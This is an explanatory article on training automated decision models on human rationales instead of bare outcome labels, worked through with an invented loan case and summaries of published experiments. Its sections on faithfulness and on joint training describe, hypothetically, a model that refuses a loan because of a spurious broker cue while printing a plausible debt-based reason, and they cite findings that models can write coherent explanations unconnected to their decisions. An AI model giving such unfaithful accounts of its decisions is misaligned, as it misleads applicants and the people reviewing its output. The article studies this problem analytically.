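# Training automated decisions on human rationales rather than outcome labels

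## What outcome labels and human rationales are

Automated adjudication is the use of a model to decide, or recommend a decision on, an individual case under stated rules. The case may be a loan application, an insurance claim, a request for a public benefit or a dispute between two parties. The model is a program that developers train by giving it past cases with the answers attached and adjusting it until its own answers come close to the recorded ones. These cases usually come from an institution's archive, which holds a decision for each case and sometimes a written reason.

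An outcome label is the recorded decision (approve or deny) without its reasons. A human rationale is the set of reasons a person recorded for the decision, when developers use them as training data. Most systems that learn from past decisions learn from labels alone. Whether they would do better with rationales is partly a technical and partly a legal question.

*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of the online textbook on fairness in machine learning by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, distinguishes three ways to automate a decision. An agency can write its existing rules into software, as many do for benefits eligibility, which requires neither outcome labels nor rationales. It can train a model to copy its staff's past decisions. Or it can train a model to predict something it cares about, such as repayment, and act on the prediction. Rationales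 fit most obviously with the second approach, where there is a human judgment to explain.

A few decades ago, developers tried to encode experts' reasoning directly in programs known as expert systems. According to the chapter, these failed for many reasons, including that people cannot always explain how they reason. Developers then began asking people for labels and left the algorithm to work out the rest. Training on rationales partly returns to the older idea, but the reasons now serve as examples to learn from, so nobody has to turn them into a complete program.

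### A loan application

An invented case illustrates most of the important distinctions. An applicant who earns $2,600 a month wants to borrow $5,000 and already pays $1,250 a month on debts, which is 48% of income. The lender's limit is 43%, or $1,118 a month for this applicant. The loan officer refuses the loan, so the outcome label is "deny". The officer's rationale, written in the file, is that debt payments are too high for income. The application came through a broker, and the lender had refused most earlier broker applications.

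The broker in the example is a spurious cue, a feature that goes with a decision in past cases but is not a valid reason for it. The lender's rules don't make the broker a ground for refusal, yet broker applications in the archive are usually denied. The textbook chapter gives an example from education. A model that copies teachers' essay grades may reward sophisticated vocabulary, because good essays tend to contain it, without ever assessing whether the argument is coherent. In the loan file, a model can arrive at "deny" by comparing 48 with 43 or by noticing the broker, and the label is the same either way.

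### The decision and what happened afterwards

"Deny" records what the loan officer did. The later result, such as repayment, default or reversal on appeal, is separate data. The two are easy to confuse because each is a column in a spreadsheet and a model can learn to predict either one. The officer can explain why the lender refused a loan, but no note written in advance explains why a borrower defaulted. An officer may have a hunch about a borrower who then defaults for another reason, such as losing a job in the seventh month.

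Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, makes the same distinction in different terms. In "emulation" tasks, the label is a human judgment that the model must reproduce. In "discovery" tasks, the label comes from an outside process, such as the effect of a medical treatment, and the model may find patterns that people do not recognise. Most collections of human explanations rest on the assumption that the people explaining can also get the answer right, which is reasonable for emulation but doubtful for discovery. People will produce explanations whether or not they can, and because they readily explain even wrong labels, Tan is suspicious of using such explanations for training at all.

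Later results are also often missing. The lender refused the applicant, so no one will ever know whether they would have repaid the $5,000. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) describes the general pattern, in which an organisation decides whether to grant an opportunity, such as a loan or release on bail, and can observe the result under only one of its possible decisions. Researchers call this problem "selective labels". In the bail example in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), judges' earlier decisions hide the results that risk-assessment tools are meant to predict.

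*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) provides notation for this gap. Let X be what the lender knows about an applicant, with Y = 1 if the applicant defaults and D = 1 if the lender grants the loan. The developer wants P(Y = 1 | X), the chance of default for anyone with those characteristics. The archive supplies only P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the chance among those an officer chose to lend to. Applicants at 48% of income who got loans did so because somebody made an exception, and they are probably not typical. The paper proposes trusting the experts where they consistently agree and using observed results elsewhere. For applicants everyone refuses, the model would therefore copy the officers' decisions instead of predicting default.

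As *Ground(less) Truth* notes, tasks whose labels come from human judgment avoid the problem because every case gets a judgment. Such tasks also come with reasons. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) describes legal and similar rules as factual conditions to which someone applies a judgment, and in a well-functioning system the decision-maker can justify the result by appeal to the rule. For example, a moderator who removes a post can point to the dehumanising passage and the clause that prohibits it. The paper also separates two questions that a labeller might answer: whether a fact is present, and whether someone has broken the rule. These are nearly the same question for a numerical limit like 43%, but their answers may differ for a term like "dehumanising", so it matters which one the labeller answered.

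Rationales suit tasks whose target is a judgment under rules. Such judgments aren't always distinct from later results, though. For the first decision-maker, a reversal on appeal is a later result, but it is also a judgment by another person, who often gives their own reasons.

### The forms a rationale takes

*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviews 65 datasets of human explanations and sorts them into highlights, free text and structured explanations. Most of the tasks, such as film reviews, science exams and questions about pictures, are very different from adjudication. One of the closer datasets has about 11,000 instances and uses marked paragraphs to support predictions of alleged legal violations. Institutions that decide cases also have their own forms of explanation, chiefly the reason code and the full reasoned decision.

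A highlighted rationale marks the passages or fields of the case file that support the decision. The loan officer would mark two figures, $2,600 and $1,250. The highlight would omit the step from the figures to the refusal, as well as the 43% limit, which is in the lender's policy rather than the applicant's file. Tan concludes that such evidence does not by itself explain anything. The evidence can also be incomplete. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) gives the example of a claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The human highlight includes the release date but omits the album's title, without which the date could belong to any record.

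Highlights also work poorly for decisions that rest on the absence of something. When annotators mark personal attacks in online comments, they have nothing to mark in a harmless one. Loan approvals are partly like this, because they depend on there being no missed payments or signs of fraud. Highlights also vary with the wording of the instructions. Tan compares one project that asked annotators for the most important words in a film review with another that asked for all the words reflecting its sentiment, so the two sets of highlights record different things.

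A reason code is a standard phrase from a list. Like a highlight, it identifies a factor, but it does so in words. Lenders in the United States use these phrases in the adverse action notice, the notice of reasons that credit law requires when a lender refuses credit or worsens its terms. *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the rule, states that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The commentary adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. For the loan, a code such as "debt payments relative to income" would omit the 48%, the 43% and whether the ratio was too high or too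 low.

People given a fixed list are also tempted to tick the closest box. The federal instructions for the sample forms, which CustomsMobile reproduces, prohibit this. For example, a lender that considers only bank references must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". If the list lacks the right reason, the lender must add it to the form or use the "other" box.

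Written rationales are reasons in sentences, from a one-line note to a full award. They have an advantage over highlights because the writer can bring in knowledge from outside the file. Wiegreffe and Marasović cite an annotator who was asked why a dog running on a race track is not running around its yard, and who wrote that a race track is not usually in someone's yard. The loan officer's note likewise adds a judgment, "too high", that appears in neither figure.

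Short notes still leave out most of the reasoning. The officer did not write down the limit, or whether anything else in the file might have outweighed the ratio. Tan argues that everyday explanations are always incomplete, because nobody starts from axioms and sets out every step. Some notes explain almost nothing. In one dataset, an annotator explained why a sentence implies that men are attending a festival by writing "the men are attending the festival". The lending equivalent would be "declined, does not meet criteria". Tan also distinguishes explanations from procedures. A clerk could apply the procedure "Refuse if debt payments exceed 43% of income" to the next file without understanding it, but the officer's note alone gives the clerk no threshold to apply.

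A full reasoned decision states the findings, the rule, and how the rule applies to the findings. Disability benefit claims in the United States produce many of these decisions. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Social Security Administration takes each claim through five questions in a fixed order, starting with whether the claimant is doing substantial paid work and ending with whether the claimant could do any other job that exists in significant numbers. The written decision must give the findings in that order. A full reasoned decision probably has the richest content of any kind of rationale.

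For decades, the judge usually prepared instructions for a written decision, a separate decision writer drafted it, and the judge reviewed the draft. The stated reasons are therefore partly another person's composition, written after the outcome was known, though they may still be the right reasons. A model trained on such a document also has to distinguish the paragraphs that determined the outcome from those that came from the template.

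### Faithful, plausible and sufficient

A rationale is the reasons a person gives for a decision, which are then used to train a system. An explanation is the reasons a trained system produces for its own decision. What makes a rationale good or bad is easy to confuse with what makes an explanation good or bad.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definitions of plausible and faithful explanations, which extend readily to explanations given by people. An explanation is plausible if a human reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it states what actually drove the decision. Suppose a model refuses the loan because of the broker but prints "debt payments too high for income". That reason is true of the applicant and valid under the lender's rules, but it is unfaithful because the model would have refused the loan whatever the applicant's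 debt payments were. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind for a court that relies on such output.

People do this too, sometimes on purpose. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2023) against Citibank covers certain store-branded credit cards between 2015 and 2021. The agency found that staff often refused applicants whose surnames ended in -ian or -yan, especially around Glendale, California, because they associated those names with Armenian origin and with fraud. Supervisors told staff not to put the practice in writing. In 2016 one employee asked a colleague for "some reasons I can use" and then recorded the refusal as "due to possible credit abuse". Citibank agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings. In *Prepared Remarks of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra on Press Call*, Chopra said some of these applicants fully met the criteria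 for approval. The recorded reason is plausible, so anyone who trained a model on those records would have had trouble telling it from an honest refusal for suspected fraud.

Deliberate concealment is the extreme case, but ordinary explanations can also be unfaithful. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists justification and persuasion among the ordinary purposes of human explanation, and a person trying to justify or persuade will aim for plausibility whether or not the explanation is faithful. Institutions may not expect faithful explanations either. The textbook chapter quotes the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, who argues that decision systems require reasons because people are inscrutable and prone to error, without assuming that anyone can describe their own thought processes accurately.

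Jacovi and Goldberg point out that human judgment of an explanation measures how plausible it is, not whether it is faithful. They want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, because any summary of a complicated process loses something. Researchers have to rely on indirect tests of faithfulness, which can disagree across tasks and models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls checking faithfulness an open validation problem.

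Sufficiency is easier to pin down. A rationale is sufficient if the decision can be predicted from it alone. Carton and colleagues give a formula for highlights:

Sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x, α))

Here x is the whole file, ŷ is the model's decision on it, and α is the highlight. The first probability is the model's confidence in that decision given the whole file, and the second is its confidence given only the highlighted parts. If, for example, the model puts 0.95 on "deny" with the whole loan file and 0.90 with only the income and debt figures, the sufficiency of those figures is 0.95. The score depends on the model as well as the highlight. A model that has not learned the 43% limit can make little use of the two figures. If a model denies by default, even an empty highlight will score as sufficient, so Carton and colleagues rescale the score against an empty input.

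Sufficiency can be high even when the highlighted parts did not drive the decision, so researchers also measure comprehensiveness, which is how far the model's confidence falls when they delete those parts. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) treats a large fall as a sign of faithfulness. If the model in the example still has 0.88 confidence in "deny" without both figures, its confidence has fallen by only 0.07, and something else in the file, quite possibly the broker, is enough to produce the refusal.

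A lender deciding whether to train on notes like the officer's therefore has four questions to answer. The first is whether a model trained on the notes decides new cases more accurately, including the broker's next client, whose debts may be well under the limit. The second is whether the officer's time would be better spent labelling more files than writing reasons. The third is whether the stated reasons are faithful, since either the officer or the model may give "debt payments too high for income" as the reason for a refusal that had some other cause. The fourth is what the law requires the lender to tell the applicant, keep on record and test.

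## Why reasons could teach a model more than decisions alone

Suppose that in the lender's archive, every applicant whose debt payments exceeded 43% of income came through a broker, and everyone else applied directly. Refusing everyone above the 43% limit would then reproduce every past decision, but so would refusing everyone who came through a broker. More files of the same kind won't help to choose between these rules, because both will fit those too. If the broker's next client has debt payments of 30% of income, the first rule approves the application and the second refuses it. Only the officer's note, "debt payments too high for income", is evidence for the first rule over the second.

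This argument from ambiguity is probably the best reason to expect rationales to help. It is strongest when valid reasons and spurious cues always occur together, but real archives usually contain some cases where only one is present. With a few broker clients who had low debts and approved loans, a model could learn from the labels alone whether the debts or the broker explained the decisions. The lender could also invent such a client and ask the officer to decide. A rationale therefore substitutes for cases that the archive lacks, and it is most useful where those cases are hard to obtain.

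### Counting bits

Rationales may also help simply because they contain more information than a label. Suppose each application has 100 yes/no features, and the lender refuses exactly when three particular ones are all present. The number of ways to pick three features from 100 is

(100 × 99 × 98) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 161,700

A bit is the information in an answer that halves the remaining candidates, so identifying one of 161,700 possible sets of three features takes log₂ 161,700, or about 17.3 bits. A yes/no label carries at most one bit, so a learner needs at least 18 labels to be sure of finding the right set, and usually more. If nine in ten decisions are the same, a label carries only about 0.47 bits on average, and the minimum rises to about 37. One true rationale that names all three features supplies the 17.3 bits at once. A rationale that names only one of them leaves 4,851 possible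 sets, or 12.2 bits still to learn.

The count assumes that nobody makes errors, that the rule depends on exactly three features from the list, and that the learner knows how they combine. Without the last assumption, up to 256 rules could fit the three named features, one for each way of assigning "approve" or "deny" to their eight combinations. The learner would then need labels to identify the right rule, though one label for each combination would be enough.

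A lender with 10,000 past decisions has far more than thirty-seven labels, so the bit count matters mainly where decisions are scarce, as with a new benefit or a rare kind of dispute, or where they are redundant. In the ambiguous archive, for example, 10,000 labels carry no information about whether debts or brokers explain the refusals.

A false rationale can do as much harm as a true one does good. Suppose the note correctly names two of the three features but gives "short time at current address" as the third. A learner that treats notes as certain will discard 161,699 sets, including the right one. A false label would also make this learner discard the right set, but it would leave many others that share some of the right set's features. A more cautious learner could allow for some false notes and wait for a second note to agree with the first. This works if false notes are wrong in different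 ways, but not if officers paste the same stock phrase into every file.

### What a teacher's corrections guarantee

The bit count also ignores computing time. A program can easily check 161,700 sets, but the number of candidates soon becomes unmanageable as rules gain conditions. In *Learning from discriminative feature feedback*, Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues (2018) worked out what a fast, simple program could guarantee if a human teacher corrected it. For each new case, the program predicts a label and points to an earlier case it treats as similar. If the prediction is wrong, the teacher gives the right label and one feature that separates the two cases. In the paper's example, the program classes a seahorse as a mammal because it resembles a horse, and the teacher answers that it is a fish because it lives in water. In lending, the program might refuse the broker's client at 30% by analogy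 with the applicant at 48%, and the officer would answer "approve, debts below 43%".

The guarantee assumes that the cases fall into m groups, each with one correct label, that a single feature separates any two groups with different labels, and that the teacher is never wrong. The program keeps at most one rule per group, and every mistake adds one condition to its rules. Since no rule needs more than m conditions, the program makes at most m² mistakes, however many features there are. For a yes/no decision governed by m rules with c conditions each, a variant of the program makes at most m(c + 1) mistakes. A lender with a single three-condition ground for refusal would have to correct the program at most four times. Rules of this kind are computationally intractable to learn from labels alone in the standard setting, so the reasons reduce both the computation and the data needed.

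The experiment in *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (2018) is only an illustration. It used 101 animals with 21 features each, and in the run the paper shows, the program made 14 mistakes before it settled. A random choice among the features that separated the two animals being compared stood in for the teacher. One NIPS reviewer worried that the method seems to shift the entire effort of building the model to the user. That objection is fair for adjudication too, because an officer who can name a separating feature for any two files has more or less dictated the lender's policy, which experts often could not do for the old expert systems.

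*Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) gives the most extreme contrast between reasons and labels. In its example, each case has infinitely many yes/no features, and the correct label copies one of them. With explanations, the learner can answer "no" until its first mistake, when the teacher names the feature, and it never errs again. With labels alone, an adversary who picks the cases can make the learner err forever by always presenting a case on which the remaining candidate features split evenly, then declaring the learner's answer wrong. With 100 features instead of infinitely many, the adversary could force only six mistakes, so the advantage of explanations would be much smaller.

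These results depend on a teacher who is always right. Let d be the number of mistakes that the best learner may have to make with a perfect teacher, and k the number of rounds in which the teacher errs. Bar Oz and colleagues give a method that makes at most

(k + 1)d + k

mistakes, and they construct problems on which no method does much better. With d = 10 and five errors, the bound is 65. In learning from labels alone, a problem with the same d has a bound of k plus terms of the order of √(kd) + d. Once errors are numerous, each false label costs little more than one extra mistake, while a false reason can cost about ten, because the learner may have to start again from nothing.

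That worst case relies on a contrived construction, which splits the useful information among several explanations so that no part of it helps until the learner has them all. Teacher errors do less harm in the m-group problem. *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2022) proves that the learner makes at most m(m − 1) + mk mistakes when the teacher makes k errors, so with five groups each teacher error adds at most five mistakes.

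*Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Dasgupta and Sabato, 2020) describes an earlier method for protecting a learner from a teacher's errors. The learner narrows a rule only after the teacher has named the same feature more than s times, where s is the largest number of errors that could share that feature. It also deletes rules that grow too long. If officers' errors are scattered, s is small and the learner loses little by waiting. If officers repeat a stock phrase, s may be nearly as large as the number of false notes, and the learner must wait much longer before narrowing a rule.

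Poulis and Dasgupta (2017), in *Learning with feature feedback*, make a similar assumption about highlights. Users mark words that indicate a document's category, and the program attributes each mark to a topic, which is a cluster of related words. A topic may occasionally go with the wrong category, but the marks must not be systematically misleading. If that holds and users don't systematically avoid any informative topic, the amount of feedback needed depends mainly on the number of relevant topics and only logarithmically on the total number. They also point out that marks are vague. Someone who highlights "filibuster" in an article about politics might mean that word or the whole subject of legislative procedure. Similarly, a loan officer who marks $1,250 presumably means the monthly debt payment rather than that exact figure, but the program needs a source for that interpretation.

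### Building rationales into training

Most developers have an archive of notes or highlights but no teacher they can consult when needed. They use the notes or highlights by changing the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The loss is large when the model's answers are far from the recorded ones.

A model with two inputs is enough to show the effect. Let x_debt be 1 if debts exceed the limit and −1 if they don't, and let x_broker be 1 for a broker application and −1 for a direct one. The model computes a score, w · x = w_debt x_debt + w_broker x_broker, and refuses the loan if the score is positive. A support vector machine, a standard method for such models, finds the smallest weights that put every past case on the right side by a safe margin:

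minimise ½(w_debt² + w_broker²), subject to y(w · x) ≥ 1

Here y is 1 for a refusal and −1 for an approval. The full method lets some cases miss the margin but adds a penalty for each. In the ambiguous archive, every file gives the same constraint, w_debt + w_broker ≥ 1, and the solution sets each weight to 0.5. The broker's client at 30% then scores −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so the model has no basis for a decision.

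Poulis and Dasgupta describe a remedy that Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko introduced in 2007. The developer makes a copy of each file with the highlighted parts removed and requires the model to tell the original from the copy. The extra constraint can take the form

y(w · x − w · v) ≥ μ

where v is the copy without the highlighted parts and μ is the required difference in score. If the officer marked the debt ratio, removing it sets x_debt to 0, and the constraint becomes w_debt ≥ μ. With μ = 1, the solution is w_debt = 1 and w_broker = 0. The client now scores −1 and gets the loan. The highlight has settled what the labels could not, but a highlight on the broker would have moved the weight just as efficiently in the wrong direction.

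For larger models, developers more often add a penalty for ignoring the highlights. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, start from this loss:

loss = L(y, ŷ) + (λ/n) Σ L(αᵢ, α̂ᵢ)

The recorded decision is y, and ŷ is the model's prediction. The text has n words, αᵢ is 1 if a person highlighted word i and 0 otherwise, and α̂ᵢ is the model's estimate of whether the word should be highlighted. L is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right answer, so it penalizes confident mistakes most. The weight λ sets how much the highlights count relative to the decision. In this design, the model bases its decision only on the words it has marked.

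Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, use a loss of the same form but replace α̂ᵢ with the model's attention weights, which govern how much each word contributes as the model processes the text. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed in 2017 to constrain input gradients instead. A simple version is

loss = L(y, ŷ) + λ Σ (1 − αᵢ)(∂s/∂xᵢ)²

where s is the model's score and ∂s/∂xᵢ is how fast the score changes when input i changes. The factor 1 − αᵢ restricts the penalty to inputs that nobody highlighted. In the two-input model the gradient is just the weight, so the penalty is λ w_broker². Adding it to the original problem with λ = 4 gives weights of 0.9 for debts and 0.1 for the broker. Poulis and Dasgupta's own method works from the other side and makes weights on highlighted features cheaper. Charging a ninth of the usual price for w_debt² also gives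 0.9 and 0.1.

### Where the penalties go wrong

A penalty competes with accuracy whenever the highlights omit some of the officers' reasons. If officers also consider length of employment but seldom mark it, a large penalty weight λ will discourage the model from using a valid reason, while a small λ may let it keep relying on the broker.

Carton and colleagues found that matching human highlights as closely as possible did not produce the most accurate labels. In a reading-comprehension task, a model got 68% of answers right from the full text and 74% from the highlighted sentences alone. Randomly deleting about 40% of the highlighted words eliminated that advantage, while adding the same amount of irrelevant text did much less harm. A loss for this task should therefore penalize missed words more than superfluous ones.

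Some highlights also left out necessary information. The model answered wrongly from the highlight alone in 26% of cases, and in 27% of those it would have been right with the full text. So in roughly 7% of all cases, using only the highlight turned a correct answer into a wrong one. A lending model could make the same error if it received only the income and debt figures when the applicant qualified under a special scheme mentioned elsewhere in the file.

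Kamp and colleagues tested six datasets and four models and found that good sufficiency scores did not predict that rationales would improve classification. Developers therefore may not be able to use sufficiency to choose which highlights to train on. The effect of training on rationales varied with the task and the type of model. The researchers think the score mostly reflects how the rest of the text affects the prediction, so it doesn't measure how much a model can learn from the highlight.

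### Learning to write the reasons

Written rationales don't point to particular inputs, so developers usually train the model to produce them. In joint prediction, one model learns to give both the decision and the reasons. Hasan, Bashier and colleagues (2025), in *Reason2Decide*, use such a loss for medical questions, including telephone triage, where nurses in Alberta recorded both a recommendation and a reason for it:

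loss = a × (−log p(y | x)) + (1 − a) × (−log p(r | x, ỹ))

Here x is the nurse's note on the call, y is the correct recommendation, r is the recorded rationale, and ỹ is the label the model receives when it writes its reasons. The weight on the decision, a, rises to 0.7 early in the joint training and stays there.

A joint loss doesn't require a model to base its decision and its explanation on the same evidence. In the ambiguous loan archive, a model could learn to predict "deny" from the broker and to write "debt payments too high for income" from the debts, and still minimize both parts of the loss. In *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, Hase and Bansal (2021) reviewed four earlier projects that trained models to write explanations, none of which improved accuracy on the task. They found it "surprising and possibly concerning" that a model could learn to write coherent explanations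 without any effect on its decisions.

Joint training has another weakness. If ỹ is always the correct label, the model trains only on explaining correct decisions, but in use it must also explain its wrong ones. Hasan and colleagues therefore set ỹ to the model's own prediction part of the time. The share is zero for the first 5% of joint training and then rises steadily to 90%. This exposes the model to its own errors in training, but the target text is still the rationale for the correct label. When the model wrongly recommends home care, for example, the target is still the reason for going to the emergency department. This may teach the model to disregard the label and write the reasons that best fit the case. A patient would then get sensible reasons for a different recommendation from the one the model made.

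The alternative is to write the rationale first and decide from it. The probability of producing rationale r and decision y for file x is then

p(r, y | x) = p(r | x) p(y | x, r)

The first factor is the chance of writing r after reading the file, and the second is the chance of deciding y after reading both the file and r. Because the rationale comes first, it can affect the decision, but it may not, since the file is still an input to the second step and the broker can still influence the result. An error or omission in the rationale may also carry over into the decision. If officers write notes like "declined, debts too high", the note already states the decision, so the model in effect decides while writing the note.

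A long rationale can also leave the decision with little weight in training. If the rationale has 80 words, the decision has one, and training averages the loss over all 81, the decision gets about 1.2% of the weight. The model can then reduce its loss considerably by imitating the officers' phrasing while its decisions hardly improve. A developer can prevent this by weighting the decision separately, as Hasan and colleagues do. Without that correction, the amount of harm will depend on the system.

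### When the notes add something

Hase and Bansal designed an artificial task to find out when explanations help. Each case is a row of 20 numbers, and the label depends on which of two numbers occurs more often. The first numbers in the row are a code for which two to compare. There were 500 codes, with ten training cases for each, and the explanation for a case stated what its code meant. The task is a little like that of an agency with 500 kinds of claim, each with its own test, and only ten decided files of each kind.

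Their model retrieves explanations of past cases and reads them alongside the new one:

p(y | x) = Σ p(e | x) p(y | x, e)

The sum runs over the few past explanations e that the retrieval program rates most relevant to case x, and p(e | x) is that rating. This resembles writing a rationale before predicting the label, except that the rationale comes from the archive. The model never retrieves a case's own explanation, because explanations often reveal the label.

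Without explanations, the language model, RoBERTa-base, got about 62% of cases right. With retrieval it got more than 98%. Training it on ten times as many cases without explanations raised its accuracy to only 87%. When the researchers reduced the number of codes so that each had hundreds of examples, the model learned the tests without explanations. These results fit the bit count, which implies that reasons help most when there are many rules and few decisions under each.

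On three existing datasets, the same method produced no statistically significant gain, with accuracy changing by between −0.35 and +0.63 percentage points. On one of them, where the task is to identify how two people or things in a sentence are related, increasing the labelled examples from 5,000 to 10,000 raised accuracy significantly, by 1.28 points. Two of the datasets were weak tests because they had only 203 and 169 explanations, but the third had more than half a million.

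Hase and Bansal suggest six conditions for explanations to help a model. The explanation must contain something the model cannot easily infer from the case. It must be relevant to other cases, an easily computed feature must connect it to those cases, and the model must be able to interpret it. The retrieval program and the classifier must each work reasonably well before the other trains. At least one of these conditions presumably failed on the real datasets, but Hase and Bansal do not establish which.

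In an experiment that bears directly on the loan example, they made a valid feature and a spurious one agree perfectly in the training data and gave the model explanations that identified the valid one. The model still didn't learn to rely on it over the spurious one. On test cases where the two features could disagree, accuracy was about 75%, which is what a model would get by answering "yes" whenever either feature was present. Even when the features were uncorrelated in training, an explanation that named only the valid pair of numbers didn't help. The model succeeded only with the fuller explanation and uncorrelated features.

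So the argument from ambiguity also assumes that the model can connect the words of the note to the right part of the file. The ambiguous archive can't teach it that connection, because "debt payments too high for income" appears in every broker file and a model can predict the phrase from the broker alone. Hase and Bansal expect language models to learn the connection from general text during pretraining, and larger models than theirs are probably better at this. The officer can also help by writing specific figures in the note. A model can't work out "48% against a limit of 43%" from the broker's name, so it has to use the applicant's debts and income to reproduce that note.

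## Experiments with highlighted rationales

A highlight points to part of the file, so a model doesn't have to infer which figures a phrase like "debt payments too high for income" refers to. Researchers have tested whether highlights help since at least 2007, but on tasks very different from adjudication. The texts are film reviews, encyclopaedia passages, social media posts and pathology reports, and none of the labels is a decision on a contested individual claim. The grounds for the label are also mostly in the text, whereas a lender's 43% limit is in its policy, not in the file.

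### Film reviews

In 2007, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko published a collection of 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative film reviews. In 900 of each, annotators highlighted passages that support the label. The average review has 32 sentences, about eight of them highlighted. The researchers trained a linear model to classify the reviews and also required it to be less confident in the correct label when the highlighted passages were removed. Later researchers credit them with showing that highlights can raise accuracy.

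Ten years later, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed their penalty on input gradients, which discourages a model from relying on anything outside the highlights, such as a spurious cue. Its main expected benefit was robustness, meaning that the model stays accurate when the cue stops working. A model can become more robust without scoring better on ordinary test cases, because the cue still works in those cases. Carton and colleagues reviewed this literature in 2021 and wrote that significant gains in accuracy had "proven elusive".

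Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, used the film reviews to compare two neural networks that classify a review by weighting its sentences. One network learned its weights from the outcome labels alone, and the other learned them from the highlights too. After training on 1,800 reviews, the first classified 88.5% of 200 test reviews correctly and the second 90.0%, a difference of three reviews. The researchers used the best of several runs, and the small test set gives each figure a margin of error of about four points either way.

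Training on highlights made the network's explanations more plausible, though it did not clearly make its decisions more accurate. Crowd workers saw two copies of a review, each marked with the three sentences that one network had weighted most heavily, and chose the copy whose sentences better supported the decision. They preferred the highlight-trained network's sentences for 72 of the 166 reviews and the other network's for 34, and rated the two equal for 60. In the paper's examples, the network trained without highlights often picked plot summary, while the highlight-trained one picked sentences with the reviewer's opinion.

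The workers saw only reviews that both networks had classified correctly. Among the few that both got wrong, Strout and colleagues noticed that the highlight-trained network tended to pick sentences that supported the wrong answer, while the other network more often picked sentences that supported the right one. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but if the pattern is real, training on highlights could make wrongful refusals harder to catch, because applicants would be shown the strongest evidence for the mistaken decision.

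### Reading comprehension and fact-checking

Carton and colleagues (2020) measured the sufficiency of human highlights for four types of trained model and often found it low. In five of six datasets, the highlights were less sufficient for RoBERTa, generally the most accurate of the four, than for two simpler methods. A stronger model may use more of the surrounding text and so lose more when that text is removed. The study did not test whether training models on highlights improves their decisions on full texts.

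The 2021 study tested highlighted rationales with BERT, a small language model, on three tasks. In MultiRC (about 32,000 examples), the model judges whether an answer to a question about a passage is correct. In FEVER (about 76,000), it judges whether a Wikipedia extract supports a claim. In e-SNLI (about 569,000), it judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Adding highlights in the standard way, with a loss that treats every word equally, raised accuracy on FEVER from 90.2% to 90.7% but lowered it on MultiRC from 68.1% to 67.0% and on e-SNLI from 89.7% to 87.8%.

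Carton and colleagues then tried penalizing missed words more heavily than superfluous ones, selecting whole sentences instead of single words, and tagging the unselected text as less important instead of hiding it. The best combination for each task reached 71.2% on MultiRC, 91.5% on FEVER and 90.1% on e-SNLI. The gains over labels alone were statistically significant on MultiRC (p = 0.0000002) and FEVER (p = 0.000003), but not on e-SNLI (p = 0.1). Each result is the best of 72 variants, or 36 for e-SNLI, so a developer who tried only one design should expect a smaller gain.

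The researchers also tried ignoring any highlight from which the model couldn't reach the right answer. This made no significant difference on MultiRC and lowered accuracy on the other two tasks. They suspect that it left too few highlights to learn from. A lender might run into the same problem if it discarded officers' highlights whenever its model couldn't reproduce the decision from them.

FEVER also left less room for improvement than MultiRC. If the best model had received the human highlights for the test cases, it would have reached only 91.6% on FEVER, and it was already close to that limit. On MultiRC the limit was 74.5%, about three points above the actual score.

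### Highlights or more labelled cases

The experiment closest to institutional casework used data from cancer registries. In *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text Classification Models?*, Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained models to read a pathology report and choose the cancer's primary site, the part of the body where it began, from 69 possible sites. The registries of New Jersey, Louisiana and Utah provided 128,649 labelled reports.

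The highlights came from quality control. Software had coded many reports automatically, and specialists checked about a tenth of them. When a specialist disagreed with the software's choice, they entered the right site and marked the text that supported it. This produced 99,125 usable highlights, averaging about 14 words each in reports of nearly 600. A lender could collect highlights in a similar way by asking officers to mark the file whenever they overrule the system.

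Metzner and colleagues turned each highlight into a short additional training document with the same label as its report. Their training set had 87,252 reports and 96,679 highlights. As a control, they replaced the highlights with the same number of additional labelled reports. They tested the models on 22,012 other reports, without highlights. They used Clinical Longformer, a language model pretrained on medical text, both on its own and with an extra layer that weighs words and phrases.

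The table gives accuracy and macro F1, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A site's F1 score combines how often the model is right when it names that site and what share of the site's reports it finds. Macro F1 averages these scores over all sites, so rare cancers count as much as common ones.

| Model and measure | Reports only | Reports and highlights | Reports and more reports |
|---|---|---|---|
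| Plain, accuracy | 88.5% (88.1–88.9) | 88.8% (88.3–89.2) | 90.3% (89.9–90.7) |
| Plain, macro F1 | 0.567 (0.561–0.574) | 0.571 (0.564–0.578) | 0.611 (0.604–0.617) |
| Phrase layer, accuracy | 90.0% (89.6–90.4) | 90.4% (90.0–90.8) | 90.8% (90.4–91.2) |
| Phrase layer, macro F1 | 0.597 (0.590–0.603) | 0.617 (0.610–0.623) | 0.625 (0.619–0.631) |

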